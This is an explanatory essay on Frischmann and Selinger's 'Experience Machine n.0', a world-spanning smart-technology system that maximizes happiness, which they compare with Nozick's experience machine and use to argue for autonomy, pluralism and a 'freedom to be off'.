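# Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger on Nozick's Experience Machine and Smart Technology

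## From Nozick's machine to a machine the size of the world

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine, a thought experiment about what makes a life good, to challenge hedonism. Hedonism is the view that how good a life is for the person living it depends only on its pleasure and pain. Nozick imagined a device that gives people any experience they want while they float in a tank, and he asked whether anyone should plug in for life. Some forty years later the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger imagined a version without the tank or the plug. Their Experience Machine n.0 is a network of smart technology that covers the Earth and keeps everyone on it as happy as possible. They ask whether anyone should build such a world, and they answer no because it would determine people's lives and tastes for them.

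### Nozick's tank

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that the person believed they were writing a great novel or making a friend. The person would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes on the brain. Customers choose two years of experiences from a large library, which businesses have compiled by studying other people's lives. After the two years, they come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. While inside, they don't know they are in a tank.

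Nozick ruled out the easy reasons for refusing to plug in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and readers are to ignore the question of who would service the machines. A few moments of distress before plugging in matter little compared with a lifetime of bliss. The remaining question is whether anything matters to us except how our lives feel from the inside. If nothing else does, a life in the tank is at least as good as any life outside it, so a reader who judges the tank life to be worse has found something besides experience that matters. Since the machine supplies any experience and not only pleasant ones, the argument tests hedonism and every other theory on which only experiences count.

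Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the machine. First, people want to do certain things, and often they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank isn't brave or cowardly, kind or cruel. Nozick called such a person "an indeterminate blob" and plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, people want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans can construct, and everything in the tank is man-made.

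Nozick then added two machines to answer some of the objections to the tank. A "transformation machine" would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the real world whatever results they would have produced. He still found these machines disturbing, above all for "their living of our lives for us". In *The Examined Life* (1989) he described a variant in which everyone floats in the same tank and receives a matching piece of the same illusion. He thought this was less objectionable than solitary delusion, but still objectionable. He also remarked that a person on the machine would not seem to make any choices, let alone free ones. These later ideas are the closest to Frischmann and Selinger's, because their machine leaves people in a shared, real world and takes over running it.

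### The authors and their texts

Frischmann holds a chair in law, business and economics at Villanova University, whose *Brett Frischmann* page lists intellectual property, privacy and internet law among his subjects. Selinger is a professor of philosophy at Rochester Institute of Technology.

Frischmann and Selinger developed their machine over four years. *Utopia?* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2016), an essay for a conference at UCLA's law school, discusses Nozick alongside two other twentieth-century thinkers. The economist Ronald Coase had imagined a world in which making a bargain costs nothing. He meant it as a baseline for comparing real institutions, though many later economists took it for a goal. Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", studied factory tasks in minute detail so that managers could prescribe the most productive way of doing each one. Frischmann and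 Selinger call the combination of costless bargaining, perfectly productive labor and a machine for happiness a "Coasean-Taylorist-Hedonic Utopia".

The machine reappeared in the introduction to Frischmann and Selinger's *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018) and again in chapter 13, *To What End?* They later adapted that chapter for the 2020 volume *After the Digital Tornado*. The adapted version, *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, tied the machine to pluralism, the view that several different conceptions of a good life are justifiable and that society should leave room for them.

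The broader idea of techno-social engineering runs through all of these texts. Frischmann and Selinger use the term for processes in which technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. A school timetable does this, and so does a website that presents a long contract above a button marked "I agree". The practice is as old as tools, but its present scale worries them, and they imagine it extended to everything in the Experience Machine n.0.

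### A machine without a plug

Frischmann and Selinger ask readers to imagine a "smart techno-social environment" that manages the whole Earth to give every person maximum happiness at minimal social cost. It consists of interconnected sensor networks and data-driven automation "around, about, on and in human beings". Large companies might build most of it, with governments and public-private partnerships taking part, and it would not need a master planner. Happiness is measured moment by moment for each individual and added up over a lifetime. Frischmann and Selinger hold that their arguments would not change if readers substituted pleasure or another positive mental state for happiness.

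Because everyone gets the maximum, the machine escapes a familiar objection to adding up happiness, that a large total can hide a miserable minority. Adding up moments also makes their order irrelevant. Nozick had already objected to that in 1989, arguing that of two lives with the same total happiness, most people would prefer the one that gets better to the one that gets worse, and would even give up some happiness to have it. Frischmann and Selinger specify "minimal social cost" but do not say how much happiness, if any, the machine may give up to reduce that cost. The natural reading is that the machine puts happiness first, then picks the arrangement with the lowest social cost from all those that deliver the maximum. Much of what follows depends on that second step.

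Nozick's machine serves individual customers, who each choose a program from a library. Frischmann and Selinger's n.0 machine serves the whole species and has no library, because the system determines what will make each person happy.

The tank also replaces reality with a simulation, whereas the n.0 machine rearranges reality, so the food and the neighbors are real. Because residents of the n.0 world are not blobs in a tank and live among actual people, Nozick's complaint about losing touch with reality has less force, although a wholly engineered planet might still fail to offer the deeper reality he had in mind. His worry about machines that live our lives for us applies fully. Frischmann and Selinger call building their machine "functionally equivalent" to forcing everyone into Nozick's, a comparison that is sound with respect to control but much weaker with respect to illusion.

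The choice also differs. Nozick's reader decides whether to enter the machine and, in the 1974 version, can reconsider every two years. In the n.0 world there is nothing to enter and nowhere else to go. Frischmann and Selinger point out that the cord and plug in the original kept attention on one person's decision about that person's own life. The cord and plug also implied that another world existed off the machine, and they removed any concern about paternalism or social engineering, since nobody was plugging in anybody else. Without them, the reader has to decide, as the ultimate authority, whether to build a world for all human beings, including those not yet born. A person who would happily enter the tank might still hesitate to do that. When Frischmann and Selinger asked the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, he hesitated less than most and ranked optimum happiness for all sentient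 beings above democracy.

### How optimization leads to cheap bliss

Frischmann and Selinger use "cheap bliss" to mean satisfaction supplied at low cost, partly by lowering what people expect and want. They argue in stages that the machine's goal leads to it, though the phrase may sound like a sneer at popular entertainment.

Economists call the costs of arranging an exchange "transaction costs". *Utopia?* openly stretches the term to cover the friction in almost any human interaction. Getting about in the physical world takes effort and attention, so a system that minimizes transaction costs in this broad sense will hand the task to automated controls. The same reasoning applies to making decisions, trying things out and learning from them. Friendships and joint projects also take time and coordination.

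Frischmann and Selinger's main example is an experiment in Germany. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher in human-computer interaction at the University of Hanover, steered students through a park by sending electrical current into their sartorius muscles, which run down the thigh. The current turned them left or right as they walked. Pfeiffer and his collaborators foresaw benign uses. Runners could try new routes, firefighters could go straight to the danger, and confused elderly people could find their way home. Pfeiffer also hoped to free pedestrians from staring at maps on their phones. But he told *Wired* that most of his volunteers wanted to check their email once they no longer had to navigate.

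Frischmann and Selinger accept some unions of body and device, such as a blind person's cane, which extends the sense of touch, or a car, which a practiced driver feels almost as part of the body. Their concern about guided walking is the reason for using it, not that it violates the will of someone who has freely chosen the destination, as a hacker's hijacking of the muscles would. Someone who gives up steering their own walk to free the mind has begun to treat the body as a burden. On that view, chewing, showering and shaving are burdens too, and so is smiling, which an app could trigger whenever a smile seemed called for. Suppose a person then sheds the body altogether and lives as a mind in a simulation. Choosing, experimenting and learning would still take effort, and the same reasoning would favor removing that effort too, for an end Frischmann and Selinger call "cheap bliss."

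Pfeiffer's experiment shows that a machine can steer a walker's turns. It doesn't support the later stages, and the reasoning that leads to them doesn't apply to everyone. A woman who lets a device steer her so that she can talk to a friend has a good reason not to let it talk for her, because she wanted her attention free for the conversation. The later stages follow only if the conversation is also a means to something else. The n.0 machine's only goal is to produce happiness, so everything else in life, including conversation, is treated as a means to it.

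Finally, the machine can cut costs by changing what people want. What makes people happy depends a good deal on their surroundings and past experience. The machine controls both, so it can shape people's tastes and beliefs as well as satisfy them. *Utopia?* concludes that the cheapest way to make huge numbers of people perfectly happy is to set their expectations very low. This conclusion rests on a premise that hedonists themselves often stress, that people adapt to their conditions and their happiness adjusts.

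A small calculation makes the point concrete. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Frischmann and Selinger. Let a person's happiness be 10 minus the gap between what the person expects and what the person has, both on a scale of 0 to 10. Someone who expects 9 and has 6 scores 7. Suppose that raising living conditions by one point costs $4,000 a year, in housing, medicine and schooling, while lowering expectations by one point costs $50 a year in well-aimed messages. The system can reach a perfect 10 in any of these ways:

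| Change in conditions | Change in expectations | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| up 3 points | none | $12,000 |
| up 1 point | down 2 points | $4,100 |
| none | down 3 points | $150 |

All three people report perfect happiness, so a system that minimizes cost picks the last row. For eight billion people, that choice costs $1.2 trillion a year instead of $96 trillion. This result assumes that only the gap matters. If hunger or a toothache hurts regardless of what a person expected, lower expectations alone will not bring anyone to 10, and the machine will also have to spend money on food and dental care.

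The machine might produce a world of happy sages rather than contented fools. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones, and Frischmann and Selinger allow that the machine might cultivate a taste for the higher kind if the extra pleasure justified the effort of teaching it. They say that nobody can know which outcome the optimization would produce, and that it makes no difference for their purposes, since the system would determine what people come to enjoy in either case. They call this condition engineered determinism, in which the built environment fixes what people want and do, making them predictable and programmable. The idea concerns what people might build, not the old question of whether the laws of physics determine everything.

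### Four routes

Frischmann and Selinger call the machine a metaphor for the combined effect of several real technologies, but they also describe four overlapping ways that events could move toward it.

One is a slippery slope, in which small steps lead to a tipping point. The behavioral economist Richard Thaler dismisses such arguments as "slope-mongering" and thinks each proposal should be judged on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a slippery-slope argument is respectable when it includes a plausible mechanism that leads from each step to the next. Their example is satellite navigation. Drivers accepted it for finding their way, and so grew used to devices that constantly record where they are. Apps that show people's location to their friends came later, and would have met more resistance if they had come first.

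Engineered complacency makes the slope steeper, because people who have learned not to question new technology will not notice when it begins to conflict with their values. One of the authors describes a letter from his son's school district saying that the boy, a first-grader, had been chosen to wear an activity watch for nine days, including in bed and in the shower. The child was thrilled. Parents who wanted to refuse had to disappoint their child and then argue with the school, and nearly everyone took part. When the father objected to what he called child surveillance, the result was talk of better disclosure and consent. He feared that the program was teaching children to accept being monitored. His fear is reasonable, but a single anecdote cannot confirm it. Frischmann and Selinger say that a similar scheme, which required college students to wear fitness trackers, needs empirical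 testing to determine its effect on attitudes.

The world could also arise from trillions of choices, each rational by itself. Frischmann and Selinger draw on the ecologist Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder gains the full benefit of adding a sheep and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each adds sheep until the pasture fails. Similarly, every app or device may be worth having, but together they change everyone's surroundings in a way that nobody chose. Frischmann and Selinger call this "humanity's techno-social dilemma" and compare it to climate change, where long reliance on carbon fuels has strengthened status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's present situation because it is the present one. They also note that Hardin's herders know they are the ones adding sheep, while users of smart technology often cannot tell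 whether they are choosing a way of life or having one pressed on them. In the authors' phrase, "we both herd ourselves and get herded by others".

On the remaining, direct route, companies and governments deploy smart systems everywhere to maximize human happiness at minimal social cost. Only this route includes the machine's goal. Small steps, complacency and uncoordinated choices can explain how people might end up in a world none of them would have picked, but not why its systems would serve happiness rather than sales or holding people's attention. Frischmann and Selinger explain this through dominant logics, their term for habits of thought that favor efficiency, productivity and happiness, which they compare to gravity pulling society down the path. Yet most of their cases concern other aims. Amazon's voice assistant exists to help sell things, and the school's watches were there to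 fight obesity. Their demand for a "freedom to be off", the practical ability to live free of surveillance, nudging and other techno-social engineering, would apply to those systems whether or not they made anyone happy.

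## The case for building a world that maximizes happiness

Frischmann and Selinger oppose building their machine, but they admit that it "sounds pretty darn good". A world of maximum happiness would contain little or perhaps no chronic pain, depression or lasting grief. Hedonistic utilitarians have the most reason to want it, because they believe that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone equally.

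### The argument in six steps

A hedonistic utilitarian can argue for building the machine as follows:

1. Only experience makes a life go well or badly for the person living it. Pleasure makes it better and pain makes it worse.
2. The Experience Machine n.0 gives every person as much happiness over a lifetime as any world could.
3. So every person's life goes at least as well in the n.0 world as it would in any other.
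4. Everyone's well-being matters equally, and people with the power to choose a world ought to aim at the well-being of all.
5. Total well-being outweighs anything that might count against building, including people's consent and their power to govern themselves.
6. So anyone who can build the machine ought to build it.

Step 1 is hedonism, step 2 comes from the definition of the machine, and step 3 follows from them. These steps concern only what is good for each person. Step 5 needs more than hedonism. A surgeon can accept hedonism, be certain that an operation would give a patient a longer and more pleasant life, and still believe that it would be wrong to operate on a patient who refuses.

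The hedonist has a good answer to part of the worry about consent. In the n.0 world, nobody's happiness depends on harming anyone else, so the residents' main remaining complaint is that nobody asked them. But unborn people cannot consent to any world. If the present generation decides not to build the n.0 world, it chooses for them too and leaves them illnesses and griefs that the machine would have prevented. Frischmann and Selinger accept that earlier generations shaped the values people hold now, including their resistance to the machine. The hedonist's answer doesn't address people alive today who refuse. It also ignores the fact that people born into an ordinary world, unlike those born into the n.0 world, can later change it.

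### Singer's answer

Peter Singer came close to accepting the whole argument when he ranked optimum happiness for all sentient beings, if it could last forever, above democracy. He told Frischmann and Selinger that he was a "sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to regard democracy as a means to an end. He said democracy might be better than any other system of government, but it had come nowhere near producing that kind of happiness.

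On this view, people are right to value elections and free speech because governments that answer to voters tend to treat them better. That reason no longer applies if something else would make people happier. Singer did not mention consent, but a hedonist can treat it the same way. Asking people is usually the best way to find out what will make them happy, but it is unnecessary if a system already has that information.

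Singer's condition covers all sentient beings, including many animals. Frischmann and Selinger define their machine as serving the Earth's "human inhabitants", and set aside the suffering of other species as important but beyond their scope. A machine built to their definition could keep billions of chickens in cages if cheap eggs helped make people happy. Singer would not accept that. In *Twenty Questions*, an interview with the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, he called the case against speciesism (giving a being's interests less weight because of its species) settled. So his answer supports a machine that serves more species than the one Frischmann and Selinger described.

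The philosopher David Pearce, who campaigns to end suffering in every species, hopes for something close to that larger machine. On his website, HedWeb, he foresees a world in which predators have become plant-eaters, fertility control limits animal numbers instead of starvation, and AI watches over and manages every cubic metre of the planet. He proposes degrees of well-being rather than uniform bliss, so that creatures still respond to what happens to them but never feel worse than neutral.

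Singer's utilitarianism may also differ from the machine's rule on how many people there should be. The definition gives each person the most happiness possible but doesn't fix the size of the population. On a scale of 0 to 10, two billion people at 10 have a total happiness of 20 billion, while eight billion people at 9 have 72 billion. A system that gives each person the maximum at the lowest social cost might result in the smaller population, because keeping fewer people happy takes fewer resources. Singer leans toward the view that total happiness is what counts, and so toward the larger population. He accepts that this commits him to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one.

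### Why Singer became a hedonist

Singer used to be a preference utilitarian, who judged acts by how far they satisfy preferences rather than by how much pleasure they produce. If people want to run their own lives, a preference utilitarian has a direct reason to object to the machine, at least until it removes that wish. Singer says the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek's criticism of preference utilitarianism and her response to Nozick's tank gave him the final push toward hedonism.

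De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended their position in their 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*. In a review, the philosopher Bart Schultz thought it might be the most significant defense of act utilitarianism since the nineteenth century. De Lazari-Radek and Singer follow the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves for a sentient being. They reach this conclusion partly by elimination, arguing that every theory that bases well-being on desires runs into serious trouble and that hedonism is the most plausible view left.

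They also reject life satisfaction, a person's overall judgment of their own life, as a measure of well-being. They find it too changeable, and some people who report high satisfaction also report surprisingly negative emotions. This gives hedonists a reply to the charge that the machine would supply easy bliss. A machine that lowered people's expectations might lead them to judge their lives more favorably without giving them any more pleasure, and a hedonist of Singer's kind would say it had failed.

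De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence to get from what is good for a person to what people ought to do. According to the axiom, one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the universe", and a rational being ought to aim at the good of all. Schultz notes that the axiom refers only to "good", so reading it as pleasure takes an additional step. The case for building a world that maximizes happiness needs both the axiom and hedonism, and neither implies the other.

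Their argument for the axiom draws on evolution. Natural selection favors creatures that look after themselves and their kin, so it can explain many moral feelings whether or not those feelings are correct. Equal concern for strangers is much harder to explain by selection, except as a by-product of the ability to reason. If this argument works, it counts against selfishness. It doesn't show that consent is unimportant, because a person who cares about all strangers equally may also think every stranger's refusal deserves respect.

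De Lazari-Radek and Singer give openness less weight than most people would. They hold that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend in public. They apply the idea to charity, where a utilitarian who thinks people should give away a great deal may publicly ask for less if that raises more. The same reasoning would permit the builders of the n.0 world to keep quiet about their plans if publicity would stop the work and secrecy led to nothing worse.

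### The frictionless market and the managed factory

*Utopia?* traces the appeal of an optimized world to ideas associated with Ronald Coase and Frederick Taylor. These ideas are more familiar than the work of Sidgwick, whom most people who build smart technology have probably never read.

A small example with invented figures shows how Coase's idea about bargaining works. Smoke from a factory costs the laundry next door $300 a month, and a filter would cost $100 a month. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay the factory $150 to install one, and both firms gain. The factory installs the filter either way, and the law determines only who pays for it. But if the factory may pollute and arranging the deal costs $250 in meetings and lawyers' fees, the firms make no deal and the smoke continues,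 because the filter is worth only $200 more than it costs. Without transaction costs, people would make every worthwhile bargain, regardless of who owned what at the start.

The economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem. According to *Utopia?*, Stigler was among those who turned Coase's baseline into a goal, assuming that efficiency would bring welfare and welfare would bring happiness. Frischmann and Selinger concede that Coase himself saw the benefit of lower transaction costs in particular settings but did not make minimizing them his main aim. They also concede that intellectual influence is hard to measure and that they may be crediting the theorem with ideas from elsewhere.

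They even apply the idea to "nudging", which Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized. Nudging means arranging choices so that people tend to pick the better option. Frischmann and Selinger describe it as a way to cut the cost of people's mistakes, including mistakes in the "transactions" between a person's present and future selves, such as saving too little for retirement. They grant that Thaler and Sunstein would probably not put it that way.

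Taylor said that "in the future the system must be first". He and his followers recorded their studies of factory work in notebooks. Where they lacked data, Taylor used his own judgment, and critics complained that this was not science. Cameras and computers later supplied much of the missing data, and his methods spread to hospitals and schools. Frischmann and Selinger stress that Taylor changed workers by changing their surroundings, so that the factory produced machine-like people along with its goods. They see the way companies like Uber allocate labor on demand as Taylorism outside ordinary employment, and they imagine similar systems managing exercise and childcare.

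Efficiency still needs a purpose, and hedonism supplies one. All three ideas look reasonable by themselves, since few people defend waste or object to happiness. But Coase and Taylor support the case for building such a world less than they seem to. Coase's bargains leave both sides better off because both sides agree to them. A system that calculates the best arrangement and imposes it avoids the cost of bargaining, but it also removes the agreement. Markets also measure losses in money, so a $300 loss counts the same for a rich business owner as for a poor one, who feels it far more. Taylor was trying to raise output rather than happiness. A hedonist can use Coase's and Taylor's methods but has to argue separately for maximizing happiness.

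### Sages or fools

Many people who want less suffering in the world would still dislike a planet of contented fools. Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if people who know both would not give up the first for any amount of the second.

The n.0 machine might offer a further possibility, Socrates satisfied, if philosophy made people happier than television does. Frischmann and Selinger mention in its favor that many people in the past lacked the means to learn the higher pleasures, and that the machine could give everyone the chance.

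Singer rejects Mill's distinction but still thinks poetry is likely to give more pleasure than simple games in the long run. He argues that people tire of games, while the pleasure of truly appreciating poetry has no limit. Similarly, he expects pornography to become boring and a worthwhile goal to become more rewarding with time. These are claims about people as they are now, and the machine can change people. If it could remove boredom, a simple game might stay delightful for seventy years. Once the game and the poem gave equal pleasure, the machine would provide whichever took fewer resources, probably the game.

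Mill's test for ranking pleasures would not help either, because it depends on judges who have tried both pleasures and formed their own preference. In the n.0 world the system forms their preferences, so even if every judge preferred poetry, that would show only what the system had taught them to prefer.

Frischmann and Selinger's objection to engineered determinism therefore applies to the sages as much as to the fools. The system would still decide what people become, and nobody would find out what they enjoy by experimenting and choosing for themselves. A hedonist can agree and ask what harm this does, since parents and teachers have always encouraged some tastes over others, and the sages enjoy their lives. To answer, Frischmann and Selinger have to show that shaping one's own life matters apart from how it feels.

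### The machine or the world as it is

Frischmann and Selinger make their largest concession in a footnote, where they admit that the choice might be very difficult if people could only build the machine or keep the present world. The machine would give billions of people longer and happier lives, but it might end free will and leave them only the illusion of it. Keeping the present world might preserve free will but would forgo those gains.

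A world that maximizes happiness would be hardest to refuse on behalf of people whose lives are going badly. Nozick asked readers not to compare the Experience Machine with a life of torture, because he wanted to know what they would give up for pleasure if their lives were already tolerable. But anyone choosing a world for everybody has to count the people Nozick left out. Many people live with constant pain or severe depression and could reasonably want to plug in.

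Frischmann and Selinger answer that people have other options: "We can build much better worlds." Some of those worlds would no doubt be happier than the present one, but none would be happier than the machine, which by definition provides the most happiness possible. Suppose that average happiness is 6 out of 10 today, would be 8 in the best free world possible, and would be 10 in the machine. People who choose freedom give up 4 points if the present world is the only alternative and 2 points if the better one is available. A hedonist will say that even 2 points is too much to give up, and that the machine is the better world. Anyone who prefers the free world has to name something besides happiness that makes it better, and explain why it is worth giving up 2 points of happiness for every person on Earth.

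## The case against: autonomy, pluralism and the freedom to be off

Frischmann and Selinger answer the hedonist by naming free will and agency as things that make a free world better than a happier, managed one. They also deny that anyone may choose a single way of life for the whole species. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever builds the n.0 world puts everyone in it, including people who would refuse to enter Nozick's tank.
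2. The people in it cannot set their own ends, because the system determines what they want.
3. Free will and agency matter in themselves, apart from any happiness they bring.
4. Pluralism is right, so a society should leave room for lives that aim at something other than happiness.
5. So nobody should build a world that organizes every life around happiness, however happy it would make people.

A hedonist rejects the claim that free will matters in itself. The claim about pluralism has wider appeal, because even someone who is a hedonist about their own life can object to forcing hedonism on others. Frischmann and Selinger don't claim to know whether any particular reader should enter the tank. Their pluralism would apparently allow a convinced hedonist to plug in alone, and rule out only plugging in everyone else too.

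Frischmann and Selinger compare the spread of the machine to an authoritarian government imposing a state religion. A ruler who sincerely believes that one faith saves souls can argue, much as the hedonist does, that the benefit is enormous and that people who refuse it are mistaken about their own good. Liberals reject the ruler's argument without first deciding whether the faith is true. But a state religion leaves dissenters, who have to hide or suffer, while the machine can change what people want until nobody dissents, which makes it both gentler and harder to escape.

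Frischmann and Selinger also defend letting people choose their own ends on practical grounds. They think it has proved the best way for diverse people to live together, try out different ways of living and learn which ones are good. This defense is weaker against a machine that by definition provides more happiness than anyone could find by experimenting, but it regains some force if hedonism might be false. A free society that undervalues pleasure can correct its mistake later, whereas people in the machine could not easily discover that they overvalued it, because the system would shape the beliefs they used to judge the matter. So even someone who is 80 percent sure of hedonism has a reason not to build the machine.

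A majority vote for the machine would not change Frischmann and Selinger's answer. They argue that respecting people's choices makes sense only if those people have free will and practical agency, and that people who have these capabilities would be wrong to deny them to later generations.

### Humanity as an inheritance

This concern for later generations rests on a distinction between being human and what matters about being human. Biology can describe what it is to be human. *Homo sapiens* is the only known species with widely shared language, fiction, and institutions that work for groups larger than about 150. Frischmann and Selinger locate what matters about being human in a set of ideals about who people are and hope to become. Each generation inherits these ideals, revises them and passes them on through its culture, its institutions and the world it builds.

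Slavery illustrates the distinction. Some people hold that slaves keep their full humanity and that slaveholders merely fail to respect it. Frischmann and Selinger agree that a slave is always a human being who deserves respect, but they say slavery takes away the slave's humanity, meaning a share in those ideals. Similarly, residents of the n.0 world would still be human beings but would have lost much of what matters about being human.

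Frischmann and Selinger find the duty to pass on this inheritance in several traditions. In an 1838 speech, Abraham Lincoln reminded his listeners that they owed their laws and liberties to their ancestors' sacrifices and had to hand those laws and liberties on. Young men in ancient Athens swore to leave their city greater and better than they had found it. A generation that enjoys such a legacy but fails to pass it on resembles someone who unjustly keeps a benefit at another's expense. Frischmann and Selinger concede that this legal analogy is imperfect, because the generation repays its descendants rather than the people who gave it the benefit.

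An ideal isn't worth keeping just because earlier generations passed it down. Slavery was passed down too, and Frischmann and Selinger accept that wide support does not make an ideal true or worth preserving. Immanuel Kant thought his rule against treating people merely as means was a universal truth, but they regard even that rule as a product of human imagination. A hedonist could therefore propose maximum happiness as the next improvement to the inherited ideals.

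The best reply is that Frischmann and Selinger focus on protecting capabilities such as thinking, relating to others and exercising free will, because people need these to ask who they want to be. A generation that inherits those capabilities can still revise its other ideals, including its view of happiness.

### What remains of Nozick's reasons

Many of the objections to the tank don't apply outside it, though they should if building the machine amounts to forcing everyone into the tank. Frischmann and Selinger complain that accomplishments in the tank are hollow, relationships are fake, and even the laws of physics can fail to hold. But in the n.0 world, a woman who builds a boat has a real boat, which will sink if she builds it badly. Nozick's point that we want to do things and be in contact with reality therefore has less force as an objection to that world, though the system may leave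 her little to do.

The residents can also be kind or brave, and their neighbors can tell. But the system has shaped them to be that way, which makes Nozick's transformation machine the closer comparison. Nozick stipulated that its users must remain themselves, and he thought that surely nobody would use it to acquire a better character and then plug into the experience machine. Its users choose their new character, whereas in the n.0 world the system determines it. People who grow up there have no earlier self whose wishes could guide the system, so Nozick's condition doesn't protect them.

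Nozick's worry about machines that live people's lives for them remains. Frischmann and Selinger describe it as a worry about an inauthentic life that others have determined.

*Re-Engineering Humanity* applies this worry to relationships using "Be Right Back", an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*. In it, a grieving woman named Martha orders an android copy of her dead partner. The android does whatever she asks, and its servility comes to disgust her. Frischmann and Selinger argue that it lacks autonomy because it can't form its own intentions or choose to leave her. They also think a compliment matters partly because the person giving it has standards that the recipient doesn't control.

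Couples in the n.0 world are human, and their affection can be sincere, but the system has cultivated it to make them both happy. Frischmann and Selinger say Western wedding vows, unlike arranged marriages, have meaning because the partners are supposed to choose freely. Many people in happy arranged marriages would disagree. Their experience suggests that how love began may matter less than whether the partners can still reconsider it, and the n.0 system could ensure that couples never want to.

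### Can a predictable life be free?

If the laws of physics already determine everything people do, the machine might seem to take away no freedom they now have. Frischmann and Selinger are not concerned with this natural determinism, but some philosophers think it is compatible with free will, and their reasons may also apply to engineered determinism.

An essay on agency and neuroscience from Biola University uses the term "leeway" for the conception of free will as mainly the ability to do something other than what one does. Determinism appears to rule that out. In *Free Will Foretold*, Clark describes compatibilists as holding that determinism is compatible with free will and moral responsibility. Many compatibilists say that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and values, regardless of what caused them to have those reasons and values.

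Suppose a woman finds a wallet, and everyone who knows her can predict that she will return it. Her honesty makes her predictable, but it doesn't seem to make her less free. A resident of the n.0 world might also do what she wants, for reasons she endorses, while a system predicts everything she does. If being predictable doesn't make the resident unfree, Frischmann and Selinger have to explain what does.

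Frischmann and Selinger don't treat predictability as decisive. They propose a two-step test inspired by Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The first step is to look for settings in which people behave like simple machines, as when a caller mistook a call-center receptionist for a machine because she was following a script. Finding such a setting is only a reason for caution. The second step is to ask whether the setting harms people, and it may turn out to be acceptable.

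Frischmann and Selinger worry most here about a loss of autonomy. According to their book's index, the chapter on free will discusses Harry Frankfurt and relates free will to autonomy. On Frankfurt's account, people will freely when they act on desires they want to have. An addict who hates the craving fails this test, but a resident of the n.0 world could pass it if the system shaped both her desires and her opinion of them. Frischmann and Selinger therefore need a further condition about where her desires came from.

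Frischmann and Selinger describe the android with Kant's term "heteronomy", which means subjection to an externally imposed will. Engineered determinism does differ from the natural determinism of gravity and genes, because people build an environment for a purpose. But the n.0 world needs no master planner, so it is not obvious whose will its residents would obey. It would probably be the will of whoever set the goal of maximum happiness, perhaps generations earlier. People today also live under laws that dead legislators wrote, but they can question and repeal them.

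A compatibilist can agree that the ability to question matters, because changing one's mind for good reasons doesn't require an uncaused mind. The contented fools would probably lose this ability, since reflection takes effort and the system aims to minimize effort. The happy sages might keep it, even if the system could predict every conclusion they reached. The appeal to free will is therefore strong against a machine that produces contented fools and weaker against one that produces happy sages. Frischmann and Selinger also have a practical reason to refuse both machines, because they would rather wager that free will is real than give it up.

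### Two freedoms

According to Frischmann and Selinger, a commitment to pluralism requires both the freedom to be off and freedom from engineered determinism. Each freedom has a negative and a positive side, a distinction they take from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles and interference, while positive liberty is the ability to take control of one's own life.

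Suppose a landlord installs locks that open by phone and record when tenants come and go. A tenant has the negative side of the freedom to be off if the landlord lets her refuse the tracking. She has the positive side only if she can live normally without the system, which requires an ordinary key that opens her door and a rent she can afford.

Freedom from engineered determinism concerns what the tenant wants. It has a negative side, that no system fixes her tastes and beliefs, and a positive side, that she has the time, skills and varied surroundings to form and change her own. Frischmann and Selinger call for "underdetermined" environments that leave room for this. The tenant could have the freedom to be off but lack this one if, over the years, she had grown so used to convenience that she never wanted the key.

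In *Brett Frischmann Addresses Silicon Flatirons 2026 Flagship Conference*, Frischmann (2026) argued that the freedom to be off is already unequal. His audience had spent decades trying to get everyone online, and he told them that universal, always-on technology is a trap, especially for poor and middle-class people. He said the rich and powerful can choose when they are watched and who may nudge them, and their children need not attend schools full of screens. He offered no measurements of this gap, though it is easy to see why people with money have more ways to refuse.

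### Friction by design

Frischmann has spent much of his time since the book on remedies. One is "prosocial friction-in-design", which means deliberately adding delays or obstacles that serve a social purpose. The n.0 machine would minimize transaction costs, which include some of the time people use to make up their minds.

Frischmann models friction on the speed bump, which is unpopular but makes streets safer to share. In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview with the newsletter speculativefriction, he said that friction should give people time to think for themselves, find alternatives and consider consequences. He doesn't want it everywhere. In medicine, for example, doctors who use AI to take notes may accept its output too readily, and friction could prompt them to apply their own expertise.

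Engineers have decades of research on slowing traffic. Frischmann says no comparable research exists for digital systems, partly because the companies able to run large experiments don't have to publish the results. The friction these companies do introduce often serves their own interests.

In *Humanity's Halting Problem*, a review of the book, Riggio (2018) doubted its proposal to add speed bumps to online contracts because he thought people would resist anything that slowed them down. He saw more promise in its proposal to stop third parties from benefiting from these contracts. He thought this would outlaw data mining and make the business models of Facebook and Google effectively illegal, and that Frischmann and Selinger had not seen how radical it was.

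Speed bumps also fit awkwardly with a demand for freedom from nudging, since somebody decides that drivers should slow down and shapes the road to make them. They are easier to defend if they leave people a real choice and if those people had a say in adopting them. Frischmann's other remedy, "slow governance", is relevant to who gets that say. He wants a city, school or family to ask who gains what intelligence, and for what purpose, before it adopts a smart system. It should also compare the system with the means it already has, and adopt it only if it is demonstrably fit for a legitimate purpose.

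### A signal for refusing AI

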